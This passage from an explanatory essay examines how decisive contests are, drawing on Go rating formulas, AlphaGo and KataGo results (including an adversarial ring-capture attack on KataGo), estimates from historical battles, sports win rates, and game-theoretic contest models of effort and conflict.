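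The current formula has a ceiling at a rating of 3,300, equivalent to 13 dan, where a player would have infinite odds of beating anyone rated lower. Labelle uses a different method to place a perfect player at about the same level, starting with the best professionals at about 10 dan and adding three stones, the gap between them and perfect play in most estimates. A perfect player makes no mistakes, so results at that level would have no randomness and a single stone would decide every game. The two figures may agree partly by luck, because the formula is based on tournaments in which most players are far below that level.

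### Do the results support the formula?

The old formula was too steep when De Vos compared it with almost 900,000 games in *Revised European go ratings*. He reported that the expected odds were about twice the observed odds, except near the two ends of the scale. He compared values of 1/a, so the factor of two probably applies to the log-odds rather than the odds.

When favourites score less than the formula predicts, their rating leads shrink. De Vos expected this to pull everyone's rating towards 1,700, the most common rating among opponents, until adjacent grades were less than 100 points apart.

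The next table compares both formulas with win rates from the federation's database, which Ootakamoku (2013) quoted in the Go forum discussion *Analysis on pro game winning probabilities*. In every row, the players are two grades apart.

| Stronger player | Recorded win rate | Old formula | Current formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 kyu | 60% | 78% | 65% |
| 5 kyu | 62% | 81% | 69% |
| 1 dan | 67% | 86% | 75% |
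| 4 dan | 77% | 89% | 80% |
| 7 dan | 93% | 92% | 88% |

The recorded win rate rises with the level of play, as both formulas predict, but faster than either predicts. The current formula is much closer to the recorded rate for everyone except the 7 dans.

Part of the rise could be a side effect of how tournaments pair players. Most European events use the McMahon system, in which players start with a score based on their grade and then meet opponents with the same score. A 2 kyu who meets a 1 dan has usually won two more games than the 1 dan, so the 2 kyu is probably better than their grade and the 1 dan worse. Another participant in the same discussion pointed this out, and added that the problem mostly disappears above 3 dan, where players start with the same score, so only the 7 dan row is largely free of it. The rows for weaker players may therefore make Go results look more random than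 they are.

De Vos later found a 2001 paper in which Aleš Cieplý, who designed the original system, had noted the same mismatch and attributed it to McMahon pairing. Cieplý's best fit to the results had a slope of 7/(3,300 − rating), the same slope as the formula the federation adopted twenty years later. If Cieplý was right about the cause, the current formula predicts tournament games well but understates the favourite's chance against an opponent picked at random.

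Inaccurate ratings could also flatten the curve, as they may in chess. In *New EGF algorithm implemented*, a discussion of the change, one critic gave an example in which lower-rated players win 20% of games at some rating gap, but a fifth of the pairs are really equal in strength. In the other pairs, the lower-rated player has only a 12.5% chance of winning. The critic then simulated the rating system, found that ordinary fluctuations gave ratings near 2,000 a standard deviation of 44 points, and concluded that errors of this size had a negligible effect. Players whose ratings are badly wrong could still distort the results at large gaps.

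The figures are least reliable for beginners. Until 2021 the database recorded anyone weaker than 20 kyu as 20 kyu, so some were up to ten grades weaker than their entry showed. *Probability of Win* found that results departed from the expected pattern for players at 8 kyu and below.

Two other sets of games avoid the McMahon problem. In *Win rate by players ranks in OGS*, which covers 17,799 games from an online server, players between 20 and 14 kyu won on average 43% of games against opponents one rank stronger, and players between 13 and 7 kyu won 41%. The current European formula gives about 44% and 42%, although the server's ranks may not match European ones. Ootakamoku searched about 60,000 games for pairs of professionals who had played each other at different handicaps, and estimated that a professional one stone stronger wins 86% of the time. Ootakamoku's first estimate was 96%,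 because he had misread old games in which Black moved first without komi. Labelle used the effect of komi on professionals' win rates to estimate roughly 302 Elo points per stone, which gives the stronger player an 85% chance of winning.

The size of the increase is uncertain, but a stone clearly decides more games between experts than between beginners. An analyst who measured a stone's effect among 10-kyu players and applied the result to professionals would badly underestimate the favourite's chance of winning.

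### AlphaGo's ratings

Between 2015 and 2017, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo went from beating a European champion to playing at a level no human could match. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser, Simonyan and colleagues, 2017) gives Elo ratings for four versions of the program.

| Version | Elo rating | Best-known result | Implied win rate against the version above |
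|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | Beat Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015 | – |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 | 96.8% |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | Won 60 online games in a row against professionals | 99.8% |
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 | Learned without any human games | 86.8% |

AlphaGo Zero played 100 games against AlphaGo Master and won 89, close to the 87 that the ratings imply. The larger rating gaps are impossible to check this way. Zero's lead of 2,041 points over AlphaGo Fan implies odds of more than 100,000 to 1, and nobody could play enough games to distinguish those odds from 10,000 to 1.

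Labelle notes that the 2016 AlphaGo paper equated one stone with 230 Elo points, which would make Zero's lead over AlphaGo Fan nine stones. But AlphaGo Fan already played at a professional level, and if perfect play is only a few stones above the best professionals, nine stones is too large a lead. De Vos used a scale on which a stone is worth more Elo points at higher levels, and estimated AlphaGo Fan at 7 professional dan and Zero at 20. The European scale sets professional grades 30 points apart, so those 13 grades come to just under four stones. Both figures are extrapolations, but de Vos's is much easier to believe.

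### Three Go programs in a circle

All of these calculations give each player one number, and so assume that A's odds of beating C equal A's odds of beating B multiplied by B's odds of beating C. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) proved in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that Elo ratings can match every win rate if and only if this holds for every group of three players. It fails in rock-paper-scissors, where all three options get the same Elo rating, so the formula gives 50% for games whose result is certain.

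Balduzzi and colleagues tested Elo on published results for seven variants of AlphaGo and an older program called Zen. Among three of the eight programs, each usually beat one of the other two and lost to the other. They included an AlphaGo variant that relied on a value network, which estimates who is winning, and another that relied on a policy network, which suggests moves.

| Pairing | Actual win rate of the first | Elo's prediction | Extended rating's prediction |
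|---|---|---|---|
| Value variant against policy variant | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy variant against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value variant | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. It rated the policy variant highest, which was reasonable given that program's results against Zen, but no ranking of the three programs could have predicted the favourite correctly in every pairing.

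The extended rating, which Balduzzi and colleagues call multidimensional Elo, gives each player an ordinary rating r and two further numbers, a and b. Player 1's log-odds against player 2 are

r1 − r2 + (a1 × b2 − b1 × a2)

with ratings in units of log-odds. The term in brackets changes sign when the players swap places, as log-odds must, but it does not have to add up from one pairing to the next. We can picture a and b as a player's position on a map. Put rock, paper and scissors at equal distances around a circle of radius 2, with equal ratings, and the bracket gives each one a 97% chance against the option it beats.

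The extension's success with the Go programs is limited evidence for it. It adds two numbers per program, and eight programs make only 28 pairings, so it was bound to fit better. A proper test would be to predict pairings left out of the fit.

Circles also make ratings depend on who else is in the pool. Suppose we add a second copy of scissors to rock-paper-scissors, and everyone plays everyone equally often. Rock now wins two of its three pairings and paper only one. Fitting Elo ratings to these results puts rock about 183 points above paper, which implies that rock should beat paper 74% of the time, even though it always loses. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that anyone can raise a program's rating by filling the pool with copies of an opponent it beats.

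### Beating KataGo by playing badly

KataGo is a free Go program that plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave, Tseng and colleagues (2023) trained a second program solely to beat it. This adversary practised against a fixed copy of KataGo, with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won more than 99% of games when KataGo chose moves without looking ahead, and more than 97% when KataGo searched deeply enough to be superhuman.

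Human amateurs easily beat the adversary, but it beats KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help during play.

The adversary's 97% win rate against KataGo corresponds to a lead of about 600 points on the Elo scale. But the adversary also loses to amateurs, who have almost no chance against KataGo in normal play. No single set of ratings can place the adversary above KataGo, KataGo above the amateurs and the amateurs above the adversary.

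KataGo's rating still predicted its results against ordinary opponents well. The rating was based on games against such opponents, which did not reveal the weakness. When an opponent can study a player that does not change and search for its weaknesses, the player's past results against others predict the outcome poorly.

The weakness was hard to fix. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean, Pelrine and colleagues (2024) tested three defences: adding positions from the attack to KataGo's training, which its developers had already done; repeated rounds of training against new adversaries; and a program built on a different type of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the original attack, but newly trained adversaries beat the three defended programs in 91%, 81% and 78% of games. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same ring.

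### How much do circles matter?

Circles may be less common among very strong players. Czarnecki, Gidel, Tracey and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that games such as tic-tac-toe, Go and StarCraft II are shaped like a spinning top. Height is overall strength, and width is how many ways of playing at that strength beat one another in circles. The top is wide in the middle because there are many ways to be mediocre, each with its own weaknesses, and it narrows towards the tip because there are few ways to play almost perfectly.

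KataGo's losses do not refute this. A perfect Go player would never lose to the ring, so the losses show that KataGo was further from the tip than its results against humans suggested. But they make the idea less useful in practice, because nobody can tell from a program's rating alone whether it has reached the narrow part.

*On the Limitations of the Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) argues that real games are mostly transitive, meaning that the better player is the favourite in every pairing, but that the log-odds do not add up as Elo requires. Suppose Ana beats Ben 75% of the time, Ben beats Carla 75% of the time, and Ana also beats Carla 75% of the time. The order is clear, but Elo requires Ana's odds against Carla to be 9 to 1, and they are only 3 to 1. The best-fitting ratings predict the right favourite in each pairing but give the wrong probabilities, 68% for each of the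 first two pairings and 82% for the third.

The European Go formula does not have this problem. A grade is worth more at higher levels, but the log-odds still add up once we replace each rating with −7 × ln(3,300 − rating). No change of scale solves the problem in the example of Ana, Ben and Carla.

Bertrand and colleagues' alternative gives each player two numbers, u and v, and sets player 1's log-odds against player 2 at u1 × v2 − u2 × v1. If v is 1 for everyone, this is Elo. If the v's are positive but differ, we can rewrite the log-odds as

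v1 × v2 × (u1/v1 − u2/v2)

The ratio u/v then acts as strength and determines the favourite, while v acts as consistency and determines how reliably the favourite wins. The example fits exactly if Ben is twice as consistent as the other two. In effect, each player contributes to the decisiveness parameter. Bertrand and colleagues report that this method predicted the results of real games better than Elo.

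However, using more numbers to rate each player does not always improve predictions. Tang and colleagues tested rating systems on eight datasets and found that plain Elo often predicted win rates better than multidimensional Elo and other complex systems. Each extra number has to be estimated from results, and most pairs of players have met rarely or never. The extra numbers are most useful when a few contestants have played each other many times, as Go programs can overnight.

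## Decisiveness measured in battles, wars, sports and games of chance

Armies fight too rarely to get reliable ratings, but historians often know how many soldiers each side had. Unlike chess records, battle records can therefore supply the inputs to a contest success function.

### Two estimates from battles

Hwang took 315 European battles from a 1908 reference work by the historian Gaston Bodart, which gives the winner, the loser and the size of each army. Hwang calls them seventeenth-century battles, although 108 were fought in the War of the Spanish Succession, which began in 1701. The armies ranged from 1,000 to 260,000 soldiers, with a median of 15,000.

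For each battle, Hwang picked one army at random as side 1, then fitted a logistic curve relating that side's chance of winning to the logarithm of the ratio of headcounts. The slope of that curve is m. Extra terms allowed for differences between armies (French, Swedish, Turkish and so on) and between wars. A second estimate used 188 observations that Trevor Dupuy had compiled from the Second World War. The input in this data is "combat power", a figure meant to combine numbers with weapons, terrain and fighting quality.

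| | European battles | Second World War |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Headcount | Combat power |
| Estimate of m (standard error) | 0.70 (0.12) | 3.42 (0.68) |
| Odds with a 2 to 1 advantage | 1.6 to 1 | 10.7 to 1 |
| Chance of winning | 62% | 91% |
| 95% range for that chance | 58% to 66% | 81% to 96% |
| Advantage needed for a 90% chance | 23 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 |

The range for the Second World War is probably too narrow. The highest ratio of combat power in the data is 7.54, the lowest is its reciprocal, 0.1326, and the median is 1, which suggests that each engagement appears twice, once from each side. If so, there are only 94 engagements, the standard error should be about 40% larger, and the range widens to between 74% and 98%. When Hwang entered the European battles twice and corrected for the duplication, m was 0.80 instead of 0.70, which makes little difference to the odds.

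The ratio form fitted the European battles much better than the difference form. With each form at its best fit, the recorded results are about 300,000 times as probable under the ratio form. Leaving aside the terms for armies and wars, the difference form's best fit gives an army with 10,000 more soldiers than its opponent a 55% chance of winning, whether 11,000 soldiers meet 1,000 or 60,000 meet 50,000. The ratio form gives the larger army an 84% chance in the first case and 53% in the second.

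Even so, the ratio form picked the winner in only 68% of the battles, against 65% for the difference form. Most of these battles were between armies of broadly similar size, where the two forms agree. In Hwang's integrated form, ρ is 0 for the difference form and 1 for the ratio form. The estimate of ρ was 1.13, with a standard error of 0.22, and four variations on the analysis gave values between 1.00 and 1.28. Dupuy's data contain only ratios, so they cannot be used to test the difference form.

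All these figures come from Hwang's 2009 dissertation. The published version, *Technology of military conflict, military spending, and war* (Hwang 2012), estimates ρ from the same two groups of battles and uses it to analyze how much countries spend on arms and when they prefer to settle.

### Why the two numbers are not comparable

The estimates for the age of Louis XIV and the Second World War differ in their input as well as their period, so they don't by themselves show that war became far more decisive. An army's headcount leaves out its training, its guns and the ground it holds, and anything missing from the input looks like luck, which lowers m. Hwang nevertheless leans towards the view that war became more decisive, remarking that the great advantage of being slightly stronger appears only in the later data.

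Suppose the chance of winning depends on combat power, with an m of 3.42, but the analyst sees only headcount. If quality were unrelated to numbers, opponents would typically have to differ in quality by a factor of about 12 to lower the apparent m to 0.70, which is hard to believe. A much smaller difference is enough if outnumbered armies tend to be better. For example, if an army with twice the soldiers has, on average, only 1.3 times the combat power, remaining differences in quality of about 2.4 to 1 would produce an apparent m of 0.70.

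Hindsight may also have inflated the Second World War estimate. Jia and Skaperdas point out that the historians who coded Dupuy's wider database, known as HERO, knew who had won when they rated each side's morale and leadership, so they may have given the winner a high morale rating because it won. The political scientists Dan Reiter and Allan Stam argued that this bias cannot be severe, because few of the ratings correlate strongly with the results. But any hindsight in the combat-power figures would make them predict the results better than any figure available before the battle could.

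A fairer comparison would use headcount in every period. Ralph Rotte and Christoph Schmidt came close with the HERO data, which start in 1600. In their results, as Jia and Skaperdas report them, adding one to the attacker's force ratio (for example, from 2:1 to 3:1) raised the attacker's chance of success by about 5 percentage points. At the average ratio of 2.2:1, a ratio-form curve has that slope when m is about 0.5, assuming the attacker's chance was between 50% and 70%. Better leadership raised the chance of success by 45 points and better morale by 27, though both figures depend on ratings that the coders made with hindsight.

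This suggests that the choice of input accounts for much of the gap between 0.70 and 3.42, but the evidence is not conclusive. Rotte and Schmidt held leadership, morale and surprise constant, so their estimate for numbers should have been higher if poor measurement of quality explained the whole gap.

### Disputes between states

The same problem is worse for states. Political scientists usually measure relative power by a capability ratio, which compares two countries' shares of resources such as population, industry and military spending. This ratio predicts the winner of a militarised dispute barely better than guessing, so an analyst who used it to estimate m would find that power hardly matters. But a machine-learning model that combines the same underlying data more flexibly predicts the outcomes about ten times better, so at least some of what looked like luck was error in the capability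 ratio.

*Modeling “Effectiveness” in International Relations* fits a Bradley–Terry model to the results of wars and disputes, which avoids having to choose an input such as budget or army size. Like chess ratings, the estimated strengths cannot show how much increasing either one would improve the odds.

It also needs many results. Jia and colleagues explain that the estimated strengths are finite only if, however we split the contestants into two groups, someone in each group has beaten someone in the other. The New England Patriots won all 16 of their regular-season games in 2007, so a model fitted only to those results could set no upper limit on their strength. Few states have fought even 16 wars against a comparable set of opponents.

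### How often the better team wins

Sports leagues provide thousands of contests under fixed rules, but comparing leagues by their win records is misleading. The best American football team in a season wins about 87% of its games, and the best baseball team wins about 61%. The difference is partly because a football season has 16 games and a baseball season has 162, so luck evens out less in football.

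*How often does the best team win?* (Lopez, Matthews and Baumer, 2017) used betting odds instead. In one example, a $127 bet on the Chicago Cubs would win $100, and a $100 bet on the Arizona Diamondbacks would win $117. A bet on the Cubs breaks even if they win 55.9% of the time, and a bet on the Diamondbacks if they win 46.1% of the time. These add up to 102% because the bookmaker takes a cut. Scaling them down to 100% gives the Cubs a 54.8% chance.

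Lopez and colleagues first checked such probabilities against the results of more than 55,000 games from 2006 to 2016 and found no sign of bias in any of four leagues. They then estimated each team's strength in log-odds for each week, with a separate adjustment for home advantage. The first column of figures in the table gives the spread of those strengths in Elo points. The second gives the median chance that the better of two randomly chosen teams wins on neutral ground.

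| League | Standard deviation of team strength, in Elo points | Better team wins | Home team beats an equal opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball (MLB) | 32 | 56% | 54.0% |
| Ice hockey (NHL) | 43 | 57% | 55.5% |
| American football (NFL) | 97 | 64% | 58.9% |
| Basketball (NBA) | 115 | 67% | 62.0% |

*Randomness in Competitions* (2012) gives similar figures, with upsets in 44% of baseball games, 41% of hockey games and 37% of both football and basketball games. It also estimates how often the strongest team finishes the season with the best record: 31% of the time in baseball, 32% in hockey, 30% in football and 45% in basketball. Football games are more predictable than baseball games, but the football season is so much shorter that the strongest team is about as likely to finish first in either sport.

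A playoff series offsets less of the noise. A baseball team with a 56% chance of winning each game wins a best-of-seven series 63% of the time, while a team with a 67% chance wins it 83% of the time. The baseball team would need a best-of-63 series to win that often.

Baseball also shows how a missing input can look like luck. Teams rotate their starting pitchers, who vary a lot in quality. Bookmakers know who will pitch, but the model of Lopez and colleagues does not account for this. For a random pair of baseball games, one won by the home team and one lost, the betting odds gave the home team a higher chance in the game it won 60.5% of the time, and the model did so 57.3% of the time. In basketball, both figures were 75.6%.

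### Rating spread as a measure of skill

The spread of team strengths can be compared with the Heidelberg economists' figures, which are over 170 Elo points for chess, 45 for a benchmark in which coin tosses decide half the chess games, and at most 30 for poker and skat. By this measure, a game of major-league baseball is about as noisy as one of poker, hockey is close to the benchmark, and basketball lies between the benchmark and chess.

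A spread depends on who is playing as well as on how noisy the game is. Major-league teams hire from the same small pool of elite players, and the leagues give the weakest teams early picks of new talent. If amateur teams joined the league, baseball's spread would be much wider, although the game would be no less random. Chess ratings cover everyone from club players to grandmasters, which widens their spread. A wide spread may therefore reflect a decisive game, a very unequal group of players, or both.

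Home advantage offers a partial check because it does not depend on how unequal the teams are. Playing at home is worth about 28 Elo points in baseball, 38 in hockey, 63 in football and 85 in basketball, and the spreads rank the sports in the same order. A less noisy game would increase both the spread and home advantage, whereas more unequal teams alone would not explain why home advantage is three times as large in basketball as in baseball. But home crowds and travel may simply matter more in basketball.

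Ratings also spread out by luck alone. If a large group of players decided Elo-rated games by coin toss, some players would be on lucky streaks at any moment. With a K of 20, the ratings would settle at a standard deviation of about 42 points, and with a K of 1 at about 9. A spread of 30 points could therefore reflect a little skill or none, depending on K. But if K is too small, real differences in skill take a very long time to show, because everyone starts with the same rating.

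### Effort that nobody records

Researchers can't observe effort directly, so they use proxies such as headcount or payroll. Jia and colleagues cite work on civil wars that uses each side's casualties to measure the resources it committed. But casualties are partly a result of the fighting. A side that is losing badly may suffer the most casualties, so greater effort, measured this way, could appear to make defeat more likely.

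The standard remedy is an instrumental variable, something that changes the input but affects the result in no other way. If the results change when such a variable changes the input, the input must be responsible. Jia and colleagues mention rainfall, which economists have used in research on civil conflict. Rainfall would be a poor choice for battles because it also affects the result directly, by muddying the battlefield and wetting the gunpowder.

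Effort can also respond to the score. In basketball, a coach with a safe lead rests the best players, and teams relax near the end of the season once their final position is certain. Jia therefore dropped every game with a lead of 20 points or more after three quarters, and every game after 31 March, before comparing the main formulas. The bell-curve version fitted the remaining games best.

Dropping the one-sided games makes basketball look noisier than it is, because the stronger team dominated many of them. If coaches rest their players only when the result is beyond doubt, garbage time changes the final margin but not the winner, so an analyst who studies only wins and losses could safely keep those games.

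Some teams have a reason to lose, because a bad record improves their chance of an early pick in the next draft of new players. Lopez and colleagues suggest that deliberate weakness may explain why the worst basketball teams are further from average than the best ones. At one point in the 2007–08 season, the Miami Heat had only about a 10% chance of beating an average team on neutral ground. Anyone who measured the team's input by the talent under contract would attribute those losses to bad luck.

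Commanders send reserves to battles that are going badly, or give up battles that look lost. If the losing side calls in more troops, its recorded headcount rises because it is losing, which makes numbers look less useful than they are. Jia and Skaperdas expect this to matter more in small engagements than in large battles. They advise removing any observation in which the two sides reacted to each other, but that would leave very few battles.

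### Who chooses to fight

Sports teams in a league have to play the opponents on their schedule, but generals can often decline a battle. Imagine 100 occasions on which an army meets another half its size. On 50 of them, the smaller army holds a strong position and would win 45% of the time. On the other 50, it has no such advantage and would win 10% of the time. If the armies fought every time, the larger one would win 72.5% of the battles, which gives an m of 1.4. If the smaller army retreats whenever it lacks a strong position, the larger one wins only 55% of the battles that take place, and m appears to be 0.3 even though the armies are the same.

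The choice of who attacks has a similar effect. Attackers in the HERO data outnumbered defenders by 2.2 to 1 on average, presumably because they knew that defenders have an advantage. Suppose m is 2 and a defender is a 2 to 1 favourite when numbers are equal. An attacker with twice as many soldiers would have odds of 4 to 1 from numbers alone, but the defender's advantage cuts these to 2 to 1. An analyst who ignores which side attacked would conclude that m is 1.

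Selection can also make a contest look more decisive than it is. If strong armies attack only when they know that the enemy is short of ammunition or badly led, their victories are partly due to good information, and estimates based on battle records will overstate the effect of their numbers.

States also choose which wars to fight. *Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025) finds that higher military spending reduces conflict between pairs of countries. Some of the most lopsided contests therefore never happen, because the weaker side backs down. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) notes that scholars still disagree about whether disputes are more likely between equals or when one side is much stronger. An analyst who doesn't know which is true, or what the weaker side knew when it decided to fight, cannot say whether the wars on record make military power look more or less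 decisive than it is.

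## How the odds change when each side chooses its effort

So far, the inputs to the calculations were usually fixed before the contest began. But a firm that is sued decides how much to spend on lawyers by weighing the cost against what it could lose, and it expects the other side to do the same. These choices can leave one side's lead unchanged, enlarge it or cancel part of it.

Two sides compete for a prize worth V1 to one and V2 to the other. They choose their efforts at the same time, and neither gets its effort back. Economists look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of efforts at which neither side can gain by changing only its own.

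Side 1's expected profit is pV1 − x1, where p is its chance of winning. In the ratio form, one more unit of effort raises p by m × p(1 − p)/x1. Side 1 should keep adding effort until the last unit brings in just what it costs, which gives

x1 = m × p(1 − p) × V1

The same reasoning for side 2 gives x2 = m × p(1 − p) × V2. Dividing one by the other leaves x1/x2 = V1/V2, so

odds = (V1/V2)^m

If the prize is worth 200 to one side and 100 to the other, and m is 1, they spend 44.4 and 22.2 respectively, and the side that values the prize more wins two times in three. If the prize is worth 100 to both, each spends 25 and has an even chance of winning, so together they spend half the prize's value on efforts that cancel out.

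A party with the weaker case can become the favourite if it has more at stake, because it spends more. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, give a formula for contests of persuasion in which the truth of a claim and the judge's prior leaning both multiply the odds. Suppose these factors make a plaintiff a 4.5 to 1 favourite at equal spending, but the defendant has ten times as much at stake because losing would invite more lawsuits. With m = 1, the defendant spends ten times as much, and the plaintiff's chance of winning falls from 82% to 31%.

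### An advantage in effectiveness

Now suppose the prize is worth 100 to both sides, but each unit of side 1's effort counts as two. Side 1 needs y/2 units of effort to produce y units of effective effort, so its profit is 100p − y/2. This is half of 200p − y, so the same y maximises both. Being twice as effective therefore gives side 1 the same odds as valuing the prize twice as much.

*The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result, that for any number of contestants, a larger prize has the same effect as making everyone's effort more effective, apart from the scale of their spending. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* (Ewerhart, 2021) uses the same conversion for the difference form, where a lower cost of effort also counts as a higher valuation.

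The two advantages do differ in how they affect effort. A side that values the prize twice as much as its rival exerts twice as much effort, whereas a side that is twice as effective exerts the same effort as its rival. The more effective side's odds of winning are 2^m, the same as if both efforts had been fixed at an equal level. As long as this equilibrium exists, letting the sides choose their efforts doesn't change the odds produced by a lead in effectiveness.

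### When m is too high

The weaker side's profit in this equilibrium is V2 × (1 − p)(1 − mp), where p is the stronger side's chance. If mp is greater than 1, the weaker side loses money on average and would do better to stay out. The equilibrium therefore exists only if

m ≤ 1 + (V2/V1)^m

The limit is 2 for equal sides, about 1.38 when one side has a 2 to 1 advantage, and about 1.08 when it has a 10 to 1 advantage. Skaperdas and Vaidya note that economists typically assume m is at most 1, which guarantees an equilibrium. This assumption is made for convenience, and Hwang's estimate of m for combat power in the Second World War is far higher, at 3.42. With many contestants whose exponents lie between 1 and 2, He and colleagues show that deciding whether such an equilibrium exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

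Above the limit, the weaker side cannot give up either. If it were sure to stay out, the stronger side would cut its effort to almost nothing, and the weaker side could then win with little effort. A stable outcome therefore requires at least one side to choose its effort at random.

At m = 2, for example, a side that is twice as effective spends 25, which counts as 50. Its rival stays out half the time and spends 50 the other half. When the rival does compete, the two are evenly matched, so the stronger side wins 50% + 25% = 75% of the time. The table gives the stronger side's chance at other levels of m.

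| m | Chance with equal fixed efforts | Chance with chosen efforts | Average effort of each side, for a prize of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58.6% | 58.6% | 12.1 |
| 1 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 22.2 |
| 1.5 | 73.9% | 73.5% | 26.5 |
| 2 | 80.0% | 75.0% | 25.0 |
| 3 | 88.9% | 75.0% | 25.0 |
| No limit (all-pay auction) | 100% | 75.0% | 25.0 |

Beyond m = 2, making the contest more decisive no longer helps the stronger side at all.

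### Losing a quarter of the time without any luck

In the all-pay auction in the last row, the larger effective bid always wins. A side that is twice as effective would therefore win every contest if both sides had to bid the same amount, but it loses one contest in four when both sides choose their bids.

The weaker side will never bid more than 100, the value of the prize. The stronger side can match a bid of 100 for 50, so it can count on a profit of 50. In equilibrium, it spends a random amount between 0 and 50, with every amount equally likely. The weaker side stays out half the time and otherwise bids a random amount between 0 and 100.

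Neither side can do better. A rival who bids 60 wins 60% of the time, because the stronger side's effective bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. The bid earns 60 on average and costs 60, and any other bid up to 100 also breaks even. If the stronger side bids 30, it wins whenever the rival stays out and 60% of the time when the rival competes. Overall, it wins 80% of the time, for an average profit of 80 − 30 = 50, and every other bid up to 50 gives the same profit.

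The stronger side wins whenever the rival stays out and half the time when the rival competes, so it again wins 75% of the time. In general, a side with an advantage of r to 1 wins with probability 1 − 1/(2r), so it needs an advantage of 5 to 1 for a 90% chance. Ewerhart proves that, as its noise shrinks to zero, the difference form leads to the same average profits, so the result is not specific to auctions.

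This makes decisiveness hard to measure when contestants choose their efforts. An analyst who knew only that one side was twice as effective and won 75% of the time would calculate an m of 1.6, even though the contest has no noise. An analyst who also saw the bids would find that the larger effective bid won every time.

The 75% also depends on the bids being secret. If the stronger side could publicly commit to a bid of 50 before its rival moved, the rival could not profit by bidding and would stay out. The stronger side would then win every time, but its profit would still be 50, so it has no reason to prefer the certain win if it cares only about profit.

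### Peace, submission and insurgency

Under the ratio form, two sides with something to gain can never both stay idle. If neither makes any effort, each has a 50% chance of winning, and the smallest effort by one side raises its chance to 100%. Hirshleifer considered this a serious flaw, because rivals sometimes leave each other alone and weak states sometimes submit.

The difference form has no such jump. An extra unit of effort adds at most k/4 to a side's chance of winning, and it adds that much only when the two sides are level. If the prize is worth less than 4/k, effort never raises a side's expected profit. In Hirshleifer's example, k is 0.04 and the prize is worth 100 to each side, which is exactly the limit. Neither side makes any effort, and each has an expected profit of 50.

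He then raises the prize's value to 400 for one side and leaves it at 100 for the other. The keener side spends 65.8 and the other still spends nothing, so the keener side wins 93.3% of the time, or takes 93.3% of the prize if the sides can divide it. Their expected profits are 307.4 and 6.7. In the ratio form, when both sides choose their efforts, a 4 to 1 difference in valuations gives the keener side at most an 87.5% chance of winning, whatever the value of m.

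Hirshleifer left open what happens when the weaker side cares enough to fight but not enough to match its opponent. Ewerhart worked this out and found that every pair of valuations leads to exactly one equilibrium. The four possible types are peace, submission, "insurgency" (the stronger side keeps a constant force and the weaker side attacks at random) and "war" (both sides randomise).

If the stronger side values the prize at 500 and the weaker side at 150, with k still 0.04, Ewerhart's formulas give an insurgency. The stronger side maintains a force of 79. The weaker side does nothing 91% of the time and otherwise attacks with a force of 112. The stronger side wins 89% of the time overall. If it valued the prize at more than about 650, it would keep a force large enough to deter every attack, and if it valued the prize at 300, the insurgency would turn into war.

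More noise can also bring peace. Two sides that value the prize at 150 each will fight when k is 0.04, since the limit for peace is 100. Halving k doubles the limit to 200, so neither side finds effort worthwhile. Ewerhart suggests the nightly ceasefires of the Trojan War as an illustration, and says that examples of better weapons ending a conflict peacefully were much harder to find than examples of better weapons starting one. The model could describe these historical cases, but nobody has measured k or the valuations in any of them.

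### The paradox of power

So far, a side's wealth has made no difference, because its effort depended on what the prize was worth to it. In *The Paradox of Power*, Hirshleifer (1991) considered two sides with unequal resources, which they can use either to produce income or to fight over it. He argued that the poorer side often gains ground on the richer one, because it has reason to put a larger share of its resources into fighting.

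*The Paradox of Power* (Heley, 2022) implements the model in computer code and sets out its equations. Each side splits its resources R between productive effort E and fighting effort F. The productive efforts combine into a total income, and the fighting efforts determine each side's share.

In the simplest case, the total income is E1 + E2, and the ratio form sets the shares. A side that moves a unit from production to fighting shrinks the total income but raises its own share. Side 1 does best at F1 = m(1 − p) × income, and side 2 at F2 = m × p × income. Both conditions hold only when F1 = F2, so the two sides fight equally hard and share the income equally, however unequal their resources.

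The table shows this for resources of 200 and 100. At high values of m, the poorer side runs out of resources to put into fighting.

| m | Richer side's fighting effort | Poorer side's fighting effort | Total income | Richer side's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 200 | 50% |
| 1 | 75 | 75 | 150 | 50% |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 4 | 117 | 100 | 83 | 65% |
| 8 | 120 | 100 | 80 | 81% |

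The richer side starts with two thirds of the resources. At m = 1, it spends three eighths of its resources on fighting, while the poorer side spends three quarters. The richer side's share of the income exceeds two thirds only when m is above about 4.3. This fits Hirshleifer's conclusion that the richer side becomes relatively richer only if the conflict is decisive enough.

The complete equality in the first three rows comes from assuming that the sides can fight over everything they produce. A country whose factories are out of its neighbour's reach would keep more of its lead. Hirshleifer's best-known example, Vietnam, could also be explained by the Vietnamese valuing the prize more.

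Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, tested the model in 24 experiments with 279 people. Participants played in pairs, and each divided an endowment between producing a joint income and claiming a share of it. Some kept the same partner throughout, while others changed partners every round.

The choices came much closer to the Nash equilibrium than to the cooperative outcome, in which the pair would have earned more by fighting less. They drifted somewhat towards cooperation, especially between fixed partners and in the sixteenth round, which suggests that some pairs were learning to trust each other. According to the summary by Duffy and Kim (2003) in *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)*, participants also produced less when the rules favoured appropriation, and under some of the rules the gap in incomes was smaller than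 the gap in endowments.

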